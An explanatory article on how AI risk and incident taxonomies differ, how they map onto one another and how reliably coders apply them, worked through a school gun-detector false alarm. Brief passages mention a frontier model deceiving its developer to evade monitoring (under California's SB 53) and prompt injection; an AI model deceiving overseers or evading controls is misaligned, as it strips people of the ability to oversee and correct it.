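# Mapping AI Risk Taxonomies onto One Another and Measuring How Reliably People Apply Them

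## What AI risk taxonomies classify and why their counts differ

An AI risk taxonomy is a set of defined categories for sorting the risks, harms or incidents connected with artificial intelligence. Regulators use these categories to decide what companies must report, and public databases use them to turn thousands of news stories into counts, such as the number of fraud or discrimination cases in a year. The taxonomies overlap only in part. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2026) collected 74 documents that classify AI risks and sorted their contents into 24 kinds of risk. The average document covered 8 of the 24, the narrowest covered 1 and the broadest 20.

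Counts from different teams are hard to compare, because two teams can follow the same year's events and publish different totals for "privacy" or "safety" without either being wrong.

A *risk* is "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence", a definition that Slattery and colleagues take from the Society for Risk Analysis and apply to the development or deployment of AI. A *hazard* is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet caused harm, such as a faulty braking system in a self-driving car. An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, though some databases also include near misses. *Harm* is the damage itself, and one incident can cause several kinds.

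A *coder* is whoever assigns a case to a category, usually a person and sometimes a language model. Coders work from a *codebook*, the written definitions and decision rules. A *crosswalk* is a table that shows which categories in one taxonomy correspond to those in another, and how closely.

Counts of AI incidents differ for three reasons. The people who compile them include different events, they use different categories, and the coders who assign the categories interpret the same event differently. The totals alone don't show which of these explains a difference. Finding out requires a comparison that varies one and holds the other two constant.

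### Schemes for causes and schemes for harms

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides taxonomies by whether they record an incident's causes or the damage it did, and this division mostly works.

The Causal Taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues maintain, classifies risks by their causes. For each risk, a coder records whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether it was an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. The coder gives exactly one answer to each question, which can be "other".

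The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF), which Pittaras and McGregor published in 2023, is more technical. Coders record what the system was for (e.g. face recognition), what technology it used (e.g. a transformer network) and which technical failure made it misbehave (e.g. distributional bias). They also mark each label as "known" or "potential", which is sensible because news reports rarely describe how a system works internally.

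The OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses. The first entry in the 2025 edition is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Another is excessive agency, which means giving a model more permissions than its task needs. Developers use the list to find things to fix. Its entries describe weaknesses without recording victims or events, so the number of OWASP categories isn't comparable to a count of injuries.

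One harm scheme, the AI Harm Framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, begins with a test of whether AI harm occurred. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* lists the test's four elements: an AI system, an affected entity, a harm event or harm issue, and a direct link between that harm and what the system did. The framework then separates tangible harm, which must involve observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur.

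The AIAAIC Repository is a public collection of AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes the repository's harms taxonomy, which divides nine harm types into sixty-nine specific harms. Coders may attach as many harms to an incident as they find. They mark a harm "actual" only when the public sources explicitly state that it occurred, and "potential" when the sources suggest it is reasonably likely.

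The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that collects news reports automatically and tags each event with types of harm, including psychological harm and harm to human or fundamental rights.

MIT's second scheme, the Domain Taxonomy, has seven domains and 24 subdomains and is harder to classify. Sidhu and colleagues place it among the harm taxonomies, but Slattery and colleagues describe it more exactly as a catalogue of hazards and harms. Its subdomains include harms, such as environmental harm (6.6), and reasons why harm happens, such as governance failure (6.5) and lack of capability or robustness (7.3). None of the subdomains is simply physical injury, so if a self-driving car strikes a pedestrian, a coder will probably choose 7.3 and record a cause instead of the injury.

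In a snapshot of the AI Incident Database's MIT page, 261 incidents fall in the domain "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", and 253 of them belong to subdomain 7.3. A reader would therefore be wrong to assume that the domain total mainly counts incidents of AI systems pursuing their own goals, which subdomain 7.1 covers.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents, hosts the CSET, GMF and MIT taxonomies. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

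### A false alarm at Kenwood High School

One well-documented event can show all three sources of difference. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert, a program that searches school security camera images for guns, raised an alert about a student holding a bag of chips outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police came with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched the student, and found no weapon.

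The events in between affect how the incident is coded. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. A state inspector general investigated. The Baltimore Banner reported that the principal had enlarged the image on a phone and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds. The inspector general also concluded that the student's hand position had set off the alert, but a company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image.

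*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the event as a worked case in a study of 1331 incidents involving children. It lists the absence of any human confirmation step before an armed response among the contributing failures. The district's timeline contradicts this. Staff carried out a confirmation step and reached the right answer, but the principal's call bypassed it.

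### Which counts the event enters

Before anyone categorizes an event, someone has decided whether it belongs in the collection. Many of these decisions now rely on four definitions, and Sidhu and colleagues give the wording of each.

For the OECD, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four groups of harm:

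- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The AI Incident Database has a broader scope than a definition that requires harm to have happened. It includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system.

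The two legal definitions are narrower. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to any infringement, serious or not, of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced general-purpose ("frontier") models, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four situations. Three involve actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and death or injury after developers lose control of a model. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way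 that materially increases catastrophic risk.

| Definition | Must harm have occurred? | Systems | The Kenwood alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD "AI incident" | Yes | Any AI system | In: the OECD monitor lists it |
| AI Incident Database | No, a near harm is enough | Any AI system | In: Incident 1250 |
| EU AI Act "serious incident" | Yes | Any in the definition; high-risk systems for the Article 73 reporting duty | Arguable, had it happened in the EU (author's judgement) |
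| SB 53 "critical safety incident" | Not in the case of deception | Frontier models | Out (author's judgement) |

The European classification is arguable because it would depend on the rights clause. Applying that clause means deciding whether a school or police force has infringed an obligation under EU law, a legal finding that few incident coders could make from a newspaper report.

Each definition in the table admits events that another excludes, so the definitions can't be ranked from loose to strict, and no multiplier can convert one count into another. If a frontier model deceives its developer and evades monitoring but nobody is hurt, California counts the event if the catastrophic risk has materially increased. The OECD definition would not count it as an incident, but would probably class it as a hazard, and the European definition excludes it. The reverse is true of the Kenwood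 alarm.

The legal counts have also barely begun. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission expected the reporting duty in Article 73, which binds providers of high-risk systems, to apply from August 2026. The amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). A meaningful European series on high-risk systems is therefore unlikely to start before the end of 2027. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents under Article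 55, for which the Commission issued a template in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Anyone who adds up "EU serious incidents" will have to check which of the two duties a figure falls under.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. Sidhu and colleagues report that an earlier version had tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, a threshold that would have kept the count at or near zero in most years.

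The rule for which incidents to include can change how sectors rank. The AI Incident Database has two charts of the incidents CSET annotated, one showing the full set and the other only the cases that pass CSET's four-part test. In the full set, education and law enforcement are nearly equal, with 15 and 16 incidents. Among the cases that pass the test, education has 6 and law enforcement 14. Arts and entertainment leads transport by 35 to 28 in the full set but trails it by 19 to 21 among the cases that pass. The numbers are small, but the coders and categories were the same in both charts, so the inclusion rule alone accounts for the change in order.

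Inclusion rules must also define what counts as one incident. In November 2025 Omnilert raised another false alarm, at Parkville High School in the same county. Staff moved students, and police found no threat. The AI Incident Database filed this as a new incident. Its editors could have counted both alarms as one incident by filing the second as a "variant", the label they use to group cases with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first report.

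Near misses make this much worse. The Baltimore Banner reported that Omnilert has sent staff in the district thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. A compiler who treated every cancelled alert as a near harm could draw thousands of cases from this one school district, while the AI Incident Database's snapshot of MIT codes covers only 988 incidents worldwide. Databases that include near misses stay usable largely because journalists never hear about most of them, so the cases counted depend on press attention as well as on the database's definition.

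### Which category it lands in

Suppose every compiler has included the Kenwood alarm. The table gives its codes under four schemes. Automated systems assigned the MIT and OECD codes. The CSET and AIAAIC codes are the author's own illustrations and do not come from any database.

| Scheme | Codes | Assigned by |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Causal and Domain | Cause: AI, unintentional, post-deployment. Subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness | Machine, in the AI Incident Database |
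| OECD harm types | Psychological; human or fundamental rights | Machine, in the OECD monitor |
| CSET harm framework | Intangible harm: human-rights violation. No tangible harm | Author |
| AIAAIC harms | Loss of right to liberty and security (actual); trauma (potential) | Author |

The MIT codes come from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250* and the OECD codes from the OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025). A tally of rights violations would gain one case from the OECD, CSET and AIAAIC rows and none from MIT, whose Domain Taxonomy has no subdomain for wrongful detention. The reverse is true for robustness failures. The coders made no mistakes, so more careful coding would not remove these differences.

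Taxonomies are harder to map onto one another when they use the same name for different harms. Jiao and colleagues coded the individual harm in the Kenwood case as "Autonomy / loss of rights and freedoms", reasoning that the student suffered no bodily injury and that the important harm was the loss of liberty. The AIAAIC taxonomy also has a harm type called "Autonomy", but it covers the ability to make decisions and to control one's identity and output, including copyright. Arbitrary arrest belongs under human rights and civil liberties. Matching the two taxonomies by label would therefore wrongly place the Kenwood case under AIAAIC's "Autonomy", along with harms such as plagiarised song lyrics.

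The meaning of "overreliance" varies just as much. In the MIT scheme it is subdomain 5.1, which includes harm from trusting an AI system inappropriately in a critical situation. Abercrombie and colleagues list over-reliance as a psychological harm, an "unfettered and/or obsessive belief" in a system's accuracy. The study of child-related incidents uses the word for both a harm and a failure mode.

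### Where careful readers part ways

Different coders can produce different counts even when they apply the same scheme to the same cases. For example, two people asked to assign the Kenwood file to one subdomain of the MIT Domain Taxonomy might choose different ones.

One of them picks 7.3 because the software mistook an object for a gun, and nothing else would have happened without that error. The other picks 5.1, overreliance and unsafe use. On this reading, false alarms are ordinary, which is why the district has people check them, and the harm came when a principal acted on an image that trained staff had already dismissed. School officials said at the time that the system was working as intended.

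Both readings are defensible, but each has a weakness. The first attributes the whole event to the detector, even though the checking procedure caught the detector's error within two minutes. The second overlooks that the principal did not know about the cancellation, and missing a text message is a different failure from trusting a machine too much. A third reader might object that both readings ignore what matters most, that armed police handcuffed a boy who had done nothing, and would find no subdomain that captures it. The student's family suspects racial bias, which would point to subdomain 1.1, unfair discrimination, but the inspector general found no racial bias in the software.

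The same dispute over who caused the event arises under the Causal Taxonomy. The machine coder labeled the cause "AI". A human coder could defend "human" or "other", since the published version of the taxonomy uses "other" partly for risks that arise from human-AI interaction. The older description on the AI Incident Database page lacks that wording and uses "other" for cases where the entity is ambiguous or is neither a human nor an AI. The machine coder assigned "other" to 8 of 988 incidents, while Slattery and colleagues assigned it to 21% of the risks they coded. Some gap is to be expected, because they were coding passages from risk documents, which are vaguer than news reports. But a gap that wide suggests that the wording of the rule or the habits of the coder also contributed.

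A codebook rule can settle such disputes if the coders agree on the facts. Jiao and colleagues allow one primary failure mode per incident and define it as the proximal mechanism most directly implicated in the harm. They chose a robustness failure, but given the district's timeline, the principal's call fits their definition more naturally because it was the last decision before the police set out. Coding also depends on the date of the sources. A coder who used the AIAAIC scheme in October 2025 could mark trauma only as potential. By the time of the inspector general's report, "actual" was defensible because the student was, according to his grandfather, in therapy and avoiding the benches where police had found him.

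Machine coders have the same problem. The OECD monitor gathered more than thirty news articles on Kenwood and attached a generated justification to each. It labels every article an AI incident, but the justifications differ. One describes the harm as distress and a violation of rights, "not physical injury", while another describes it as both physical and psychological. One calls the harm indirect and, in the next sentence, a direct result of the malfunction. Counting the labels would give a stable figure, but a count of physical harms based on the justifications would depend on which article the model was processing.

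## Choosing between one shared taxonomy and several linked ones

Suppose an analyst has incidents coded under MIT's Domain Taxonomy and wants to compare them with a count that uses the OECD's harm types. The analyst can merge the two schemes into a new one, keep both and link them with a crosswalk, or recode the original cases. The best option depends mainly on the question the analyst wants to answer, and secondarily on the budget.

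For example, a transport ministry might want to know how many of the 253 incidents under MIT's subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, injured someone. Merging the taxonomies won't help, because that only rearranges categories and the MIT codes don't record injuries. A crosswalk would show that 7.3 sometimes overlaps with physical harm, but not how many of the incidents involved injuries. To get that number, someone has to reopen the 253 files. But if the ministry only wants to know which published risk lists mention robustness, it can find out from a merged list in minutes.

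| Option | The work | Main cost | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | Sort the categories of every scheme into a new set | Loses detail, and someone must maintain the result | Which risks has anyone listed, and which lists leave them out? |
| Link | Judge how closely each category in one scheme matches those in the other | Can't recover facts that neither scheme recorded | Roughly how do two published sets of figures relate? |
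| Recode | Code every original case again under one scheme | Coder time for every case, and access to the records | How many cases of one kind occurred, by a single rule? |

The best practical argument for merging is probably that the work of linking grows quickly with the number of schemes. Two schemes need only one crosswalk, but connecting every pair among *n* schemes takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so five schemes need 10, and the 74 documents in the MIT AI Risk Repository would need 2,701. With a merged scheme as a hub, 74 crosswalks are enough, one from each document to the hub.

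The drawback is that two categories with little in common can map to the same hub category. MIT's subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation includes AI-assisted plagiarism, impersonation for money and the creation of humiliating sexual imagery. If one risk list has a category for academic cheating and another has one for deepfake pornography, both map to this subdomain.

Recoding avoids this but takes the most work per case. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, two CSET annotators independently classified every incident, followed by peer review and random quality checks. Classifying 750 incidents this way takes 1,500 codings before any review.

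Language models have greatly reduced the work of recoding. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that classified the database's full set of incident reports under MIT's taxonomies. In November 2024, the OECD changed how its monitor classifies events, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes work to annotate older incidents by the new method for consistency.

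### How the MIT repository merged 74 documents

Slattery and colleagues carried out the largest merger of AI risk taxonomies so far. They gathered documents, extracted the risks from them, adapted two existing taxonomies until the risks fitted, and then assigned each risk to categories.

The search began in April 2024 with an academic database and seven preprint servers. These sources, along with reference lists and expert suggestions, produced 17,288 records. A machine-learning tool ranked the records by likely relevance, and the team stopped screening after 7,945, when they were no longer finding relevant documents. They read 91 in full and kept 43. Later recommendations added 31 more by December 2025, for a total of 74. The team left out documents that were not in English or that covered only one sector or kind of risk, so a detailed scheme for medical diagnostics, for example, would be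 excluded.

Five researchers on the project then copied each category and subcategory in its original wording, which gave 1,725 risks. A "risk" in the repository is therefore a category or subcategory from one document, so the same worry can appear dozens of times if dozens of documents mention it.

The team sorted these entries using *best-fit framework synthesis*. In this method, researchers choose a published scheme that looks suitable and try to code their material with it. They then look for themes in whatever doesn't fit, revise the categories to fit those themes, and code again until the scheme stops changing.

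The Causal Taxonomy started from Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 *Taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI*, which was simple, widely cited and clearly defined. Yampolskiy distinguishes systems that become dangerous before deployment from those that do so after. He also gives four possible causes of the danger: someone's deliberate action, someone's mistake, the environment, or the system becoming dangerous independently. For example, if a person uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, the timing is post-deployment and the cause is "on purpose".

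Three rounds of revision turned Yampolskiy's taxonomy into the MIT version's three questions about entity, intent and timing. The main change is that Yampolskiy's causes combine who acted with whether they meant to, while the MIT version separates them. A coder can therefore record both that an AI system caused a harm and that the harm was an expected result of pursuing its goal.

The Domain Taxonomy grew out of a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. The earlier taxonomy had six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harm. The risks that most often did not fit these areas were failures and limitations of AI systems, security vulnerabilities, and problems of competition and governance.

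MIT's first six domains are recognisable versions of Weidinger's six areas. The privacy domain now includes security vulnerabilities, and the socioeconomic domain includes competition and governance. A seventh domain, for system failures, also covers AI systems pursuing their own goals, opaque decision-making and the welfare of AI systems.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting scheme acts as a "lens" on everything that follows. The missing injury category is a likely example. A scheme for systems that produce text has little need for one, and the entries that led to revisions were mostly about why systems fail. A team that started from a taxonomy of product accidents would probably have put physical injury near the top.

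### What the repository's percentages measure

Three authors did the final coding, with one coder per risk, and discussed risks with the team where relevant. They coded 1,480 of the 1,725 risks (86%) under the Causal Taxonomy and 1,506 (87%) under the Domain Taxonomy.

Of the 245 risks without a causal code, 136 had too little information and 87 didn't meet the team's definition of a risk. For example, an entry that read "Governance - Regulation" didn't describe the danger. The remaining 22 may have been left uncoded because their descriptions were too broad.

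The team had revised the categories until these same risks fitted, so the 87% isn't an independent test of the taxonomy. A fairer test would use documents that weren't used to develop it. Neither percentage measures accuracy, because a risk counted as fitting can still be in the wrong category.

The two taxonomies also treat overlap differently. If a risk spans several options in the Causal Taxonomy, the coder chooses "other". This makes it harder to tell how many risks arise during AI development. 13% of the coded risks are marked pre-deployment, but another 25% are marked "other" because they span both phases or don't specify one, so the share that involves the pre-deployment phase could be anywhere from 13% to 38%.

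Categories in the Domain Taxonomy may overlap, but coders assign each risk only to the "single most relevant category". AI-generated disinformation, for example, belongs under both misinformation and malicious use, so the coder has to choose one. Each coded risk therefore counts only once in the totals, but a reader who looks up one subdomain will miss relevant risks filed under another.

The tie-break rule probably also affects the finding that the average document covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains. If a document raises disinformation once, it gets credit for one subdomain even if its writers had two problems in mind, so some documents may cover more subdomains than they get credit for. But only 3% of documents mention the welfare of AI systems and 7% mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and the rule is unlikely to explain gaps that large.

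The percentages also depend on how finely each document divides its subject. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the first release had about 770 risks from 43 documents, or 18 per document. The April 2025 release added about 600 risks from only nine documents, or 67 per document. A few long lists can therefore shift the percentages for the whole database. These figures are approximate, since the rounded figures for all four releases add up to more than 1,725.

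Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could direct training requirements at the risks attributed to humans, a little under 40% of the total, and technical standards at the 42% attributed to AI systems. The distinction may well be useful to a regulator, but the percentages are a poor guide to how much effort each group of risks deserves. They are based on the number of risks listed in each group, and Slattery and colleagues say that the repository doesn't capture likelihood or severity.

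The biggest gap is the lack of evidence about reliability. Slattery and colleagues state that they have run no formal validation study of whether independent users can reliably categorise new risks, and they call for tests with outside coders. They report that two screeners agreed on 21 of 23 records in a trial and on every full text they both read, but those figures measure agreement about which documents to include. They don't show whether two people would put the same risk in the same subdomain, and nobody can work that out from the finished database because only one person coded each risk.

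The MIT AI Risk Repository numbers two of its categories differently in its published paper and on its website. In the paper, 4.2 covers cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 covers fraud, but the website's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page swaps them. An analyst who matched categories by number across two files, one using each numbering, would count scams as weapons development.

The repository is a good checklist and probably the best available hub for comparing risk lists. But it doesn't provide incident counts, so anyone who wants those under MIT's categories still has to code the incidents.

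### Why the AI Incident Database keeps several taxonomies

The AI Incident Database allows several taxonomies to describe the same incidents and doesn't try to reconcile them. When the first one launched, McGregor (2021) explained in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that the database does not offer "one canonical source of truth", because reasonable parties will have well-founded reasons to classify an incident differently.

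The case for several linked taxonomies is persuasive when people disagree about which aspect of an event matters. An engineer wants to know why the Kenwood detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and a civil-rights lawyer wants to know what happened to the student. Linking a taxonomy of causes to a taxonomy of harms can serve both.

The case for several linked taxonomies is weaker when people disagree about how to apply a single one. If one coder files Kenwood under MIT's 7.3 and another files it under 5.1, they are answering the same question differently, and they need a better rule rather than a second taxonomy. The AI Incident Database's editors seem to recognise this, as its *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) requires new taxonomies to have definitions clear enough to resolve classification disputes.

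Under the same policy, a new taxonomy also shouldn't substantially duplicate an existing one or blame the parties involved. Its categories should have unique identifiers and ideally be mappable to other major taxonomies. The editors also prefer organisations that will maintain their taxonomy and keep applying it to new incidents.

They have good reason to ask for that. In 2021, CSET's first taxonomy covered every incident in the AI Incident Database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2024 the database had more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had codes from CSET's harm taxonomy and 188 had codes from GMF, the taxonomy of technical failures. At most 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database, could therefore have had both, so anyone studying which technical failures lead to which harms would have had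 to rely on a subset that may not be typical.

This history also qualifies Sidhu and colleagues' observation that no hosted taxonomy covers the full database. CSET covered the full database when it was small, and Mylius's tool processed the full dataset in 2025, but coverage falls behind unless someone keeps coding new incidents as they arrive.

Some gaps arise from a taxonomy's scope rather than from the labour of coding. GMF covers technical failures, but a convincing deepfake involves none, since the software did what its user wanted. Paeth and colleagues conclude that coders need not apply GMF to such cases. Under a single compulsory taxonomy, coders would have to give these cases a code anyway, and would presumably put many of them under "other".

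Sidhu and colleagues make the most careful argument for keeping several taxonomies. A legal definition of an incident determines who must report, so conflicting definitions cause friction and governments must eventually reconcile them. But a database can use several taxonomies at once to answer different questions about the same incident.

Sidhu and colleagues' argument for keeping several taxonomies works for GMF and CSET's harm framework, because GMF records causes and CSET records harms. It's weaker for CSET, AIAAIC and the OECD, which all sort harms. A reader who finds three different totals for human-rights violations gains little from having three taxonomies. Sidhu and colleagues also write that analysing whole populations of incidents requires a common taxonomy and reporting system, so their argument doesn't extend to that kind of analysis.

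Institutions also have different reasons to collect incident reports. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) separates attacks on AI systems, deliberate misuse, and accidents. Companies already collaborate on attacks because doing so makes their products more secure. Collaborating on accidents is politically harder because the records that would help prevent future accidents also bear on product liability. If companies would readily share attack records but resist sharing accident records, a single compulsory scheme for both could easily stall over the accident records.

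McGregor treats misuse as a security incident when someone gets a hosted model to help with a task it is supposed to refuse. The same request can therefore fall into different categories depending on the provider's rules.

### The OECD's common reporting framework

The main argument for a standard is that it would help people who analyse incident data. Agarwal and Nene argue in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) that a standard reporting mechanism would allow systematic collection and help to uncover trends. The most developed proposal is the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), which sets out 29 criteria, in effect the fields on an incident form.

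Perset and colleagues started with 88 possible criteria from four sources: the AI Incident Database and the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, portal for product recalls and incident monitor. They kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources, then added another 19 that supplied important information the ten lacked.

Three of the four sources belong to the OECD, so a criterion could qualify as common without appearing in anyone else's framework. Agreement among three of the four is therefore weaker evidence of consensus than it would be if they came from different organizations, though the choice of criteria may still be sound.

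Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description;
- how the AI system relates to the incident;
- information about the submitter;
- supporting material;
- severity;
- harm type.

The date, the country, the name and version of the system, and the organisation that developed or deployed it are all optional. A report could meet every mandatory requirement and still be impossible to place in a year or a country. The supporting material will often be a dated news article, but a company's internal report might not give a date. Having few mandatory criteria makes reporting easier, which matters for a form that anyone may fill in. The framework lets other users make more criteria mandatory, and anyone who plans to publish trends should require the date and country.

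The harm type field has seven options plus "other", and reporters may select several. In a case like Kenwood, a reporter can record both the psychological harm and the violation of rights. The field for how the system relates to the incident also allows several answers, so a reporter could select both "contributing factor" and "human error" instead of choosing between the detector and the principal. The disadvantage is that the harm type totals can add up to more than the number of incidents.

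One option in that field combines "overreliance and intentional misuse", so it could cover both a nurse who trusts a faulty diagnosis and a fraudster who clones a voice. If a country published only the count for that option, no crosswalk could separate careless users from malicious ones. An analyst would have to read the descriptions to tell them apart.

Perset and colleagues argue that countries should align their reporting now, because doing so retroactively would be costly and inefficient. They apply this argument equally to the facts recorded about an incident and the categories assigned to it, but it is much more convincing for the facts. If the incident descriptions survive, coders or language models can assign new categories years later, as Mylius and the OECD's own monitor have begun to do. But if nobody recorded the software version or the number of people affected, a new taxonomy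 won't recover that information.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

The OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* page lists the framework as non-binding, and Perset and colleagues present it as a complement to national schemes. The clearest sign of adoption is a project to turn it into an international standard, ISO/IEC 25870.

*Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, written by the draft's editor, Garris, describes how the standard is being developed. In spring 2025 the OECD presented its framework to SC 42, the joint AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and asked it to develop a standard. The committee agreed, and work began that July. By May 2026 there was a working draft with 36 data elements, seven more than the OECD's list, and a target date of October 2027. Three more drafts must follow before publication, so nobody can yet claim to comply with a finished standard.

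The project's title, and perhaps its scope, has become more modest. The proposal was called a "common reporting framework" on the *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence* page of BSI, the British standards body. The current title on the ISO page refers only to "data elements". Garris lists what the standard won't cover, including when someone should report an incident, who should report it and to whom.

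These omissions greatly affect counting. Two countries could use the same form, one to report every near miss and the other only deaths, and both would follow the standard.

The draft also broadens the meaning of "incident" to any event that "results or can result in harm", including near misses, whereas the OECD keeps hazards separate. The draft is meant to stay compatible with older OECD reports, and its severity field may preserve the distinction between incidents and hazards. But a total labelled "AI incidents" would cover more events under the ISO/IEC definition than under the OECD's, even if every form had the same fields.

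The European Commission has adopted the OECD framework more loosely. It said in September 2025 that it seeks to align its approach to serious incidents with the framework, but the forms still collect different information. Sidhu and colleagues found that the Commission's draft templates record product details, such as the serial number and software version, and include broad questions about what went wrong. The OECD form covers the exact product in less detail and how people used the system in more, and it provides ready-made options for causes. The Commission also focuses on affected users, while the OECD lists groups such as children, workers and businesses.

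*AI Incident Management*, a presentation by NIST, the US federal standards institute, lists ISO/IEC 25870 among the existing resources for NIST's work. NIST plans separate workstreams for attacks on AI and for misuse and malfunction.

The OECD itself doesn't use one set of categories for everything. Its monitor tags incidents with criteria from the framework, but the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 thematic clusters, with themes such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks. Grouping by theme makes sense for a study of media attention, since a theme like child safety can involve several types of harm. Adopting a common form therefore doesn't remove the need for other taxonomies.

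### Which uses need identical categories

Much of the disagreement between supporters of one shared taxonomy and supporters of several linked ones disappears once it is clear what the taxonomy will be used for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that proposals for incident reporting systems have different and even conflicting policy goals, so they probably don't all need the same data.

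| Use | Identical categories needed? | Shared fields that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing counts between countries or years | Yes, for the categories compared | Date, country, rule for inclusion |
| Finding the same event in two databases | No | Date, place, system, links to sources |
| Tracing earlier failures of a product | No | System name and version, developer |
| Passing a report to another authority | No | Description, system, contact details |
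| Checking a company's risk list for gaps | One broad reference list is enough | None |

Linking taxonomies isn't enough to make counts comparable. If one regulator files voice-cloning scams under fraud and another files them under privacy, part of the difference between their fraud totals comes from how they file these cases. A crosswalk can reveal the mismatch but can't show how many cases to move. To compare totals, the regulators need to use the same category from the start or recode the cases later.

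Even then, they only need to agree on what they compare. Two countries that want to compare deaths need the same rule for when a death counts as caused by an AI system, but not a common definition of psychological harm, which is far harder to agree on. A small core of identical categories, with local categories around it, would therefore meet most statistical needs with much less effort than a complete shared taxonomy. The core should start with outcomes that leave records, such as deaths and financial losses. The OECD form already has an optional box for both.

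The other uses in the table depend on facts about the incident. An investigator looking for earlier failures of the Kenwood detector needs the product's name and version, regardless of whether another database filed those failures under robustness or overreliance. When databases record the same facts, it is also easier to keep several taxonomies, because analysts can match an incident across two databases and compare the codes it received in each.

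Recoding cases under a different taxonomy requires access to the records. Anyone can recode a public database by reading its news reports. If a regulator keeps company reports confidential and publishes only totals, outside researchers can't re-sort the cases and have to use the categories the regulator chose at the start. Agreeing on core categories in advance is therefore more urgent for confidential reporting schemes than for public databases.

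## Building a table that links two taxonomies

If two organisations have published figures under different taxonomies and nobody can reopen the cases, a crosswalk is usually the only way to relate the figures. Many crosswalks have just two columns, one per taxonomy, with a row for each pair of categories that someone considered similar. *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)* (Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a two-column file that pairs "limb" in a database of human anatomy with "limb" in one that covers many species. A reader can't tell from the file that the second term is broader.

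A useful crosswalk therefore also records how the two categories relate, in which direction, why the mapper thinks so, and who the mapper was.

### Comparing definitions instead of labels

The first step is to state the mapping's purpose. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes NIST's method for mapping cybersecurity and privacy documents. It recommends writing down who will use the mapping and why, which kinds of concept it covers, its direction and how exhaustive it will be. One sentence can do this, such as "Ministry analysts need to know which OECD harm types could include the incidents in each MIT subdomain."

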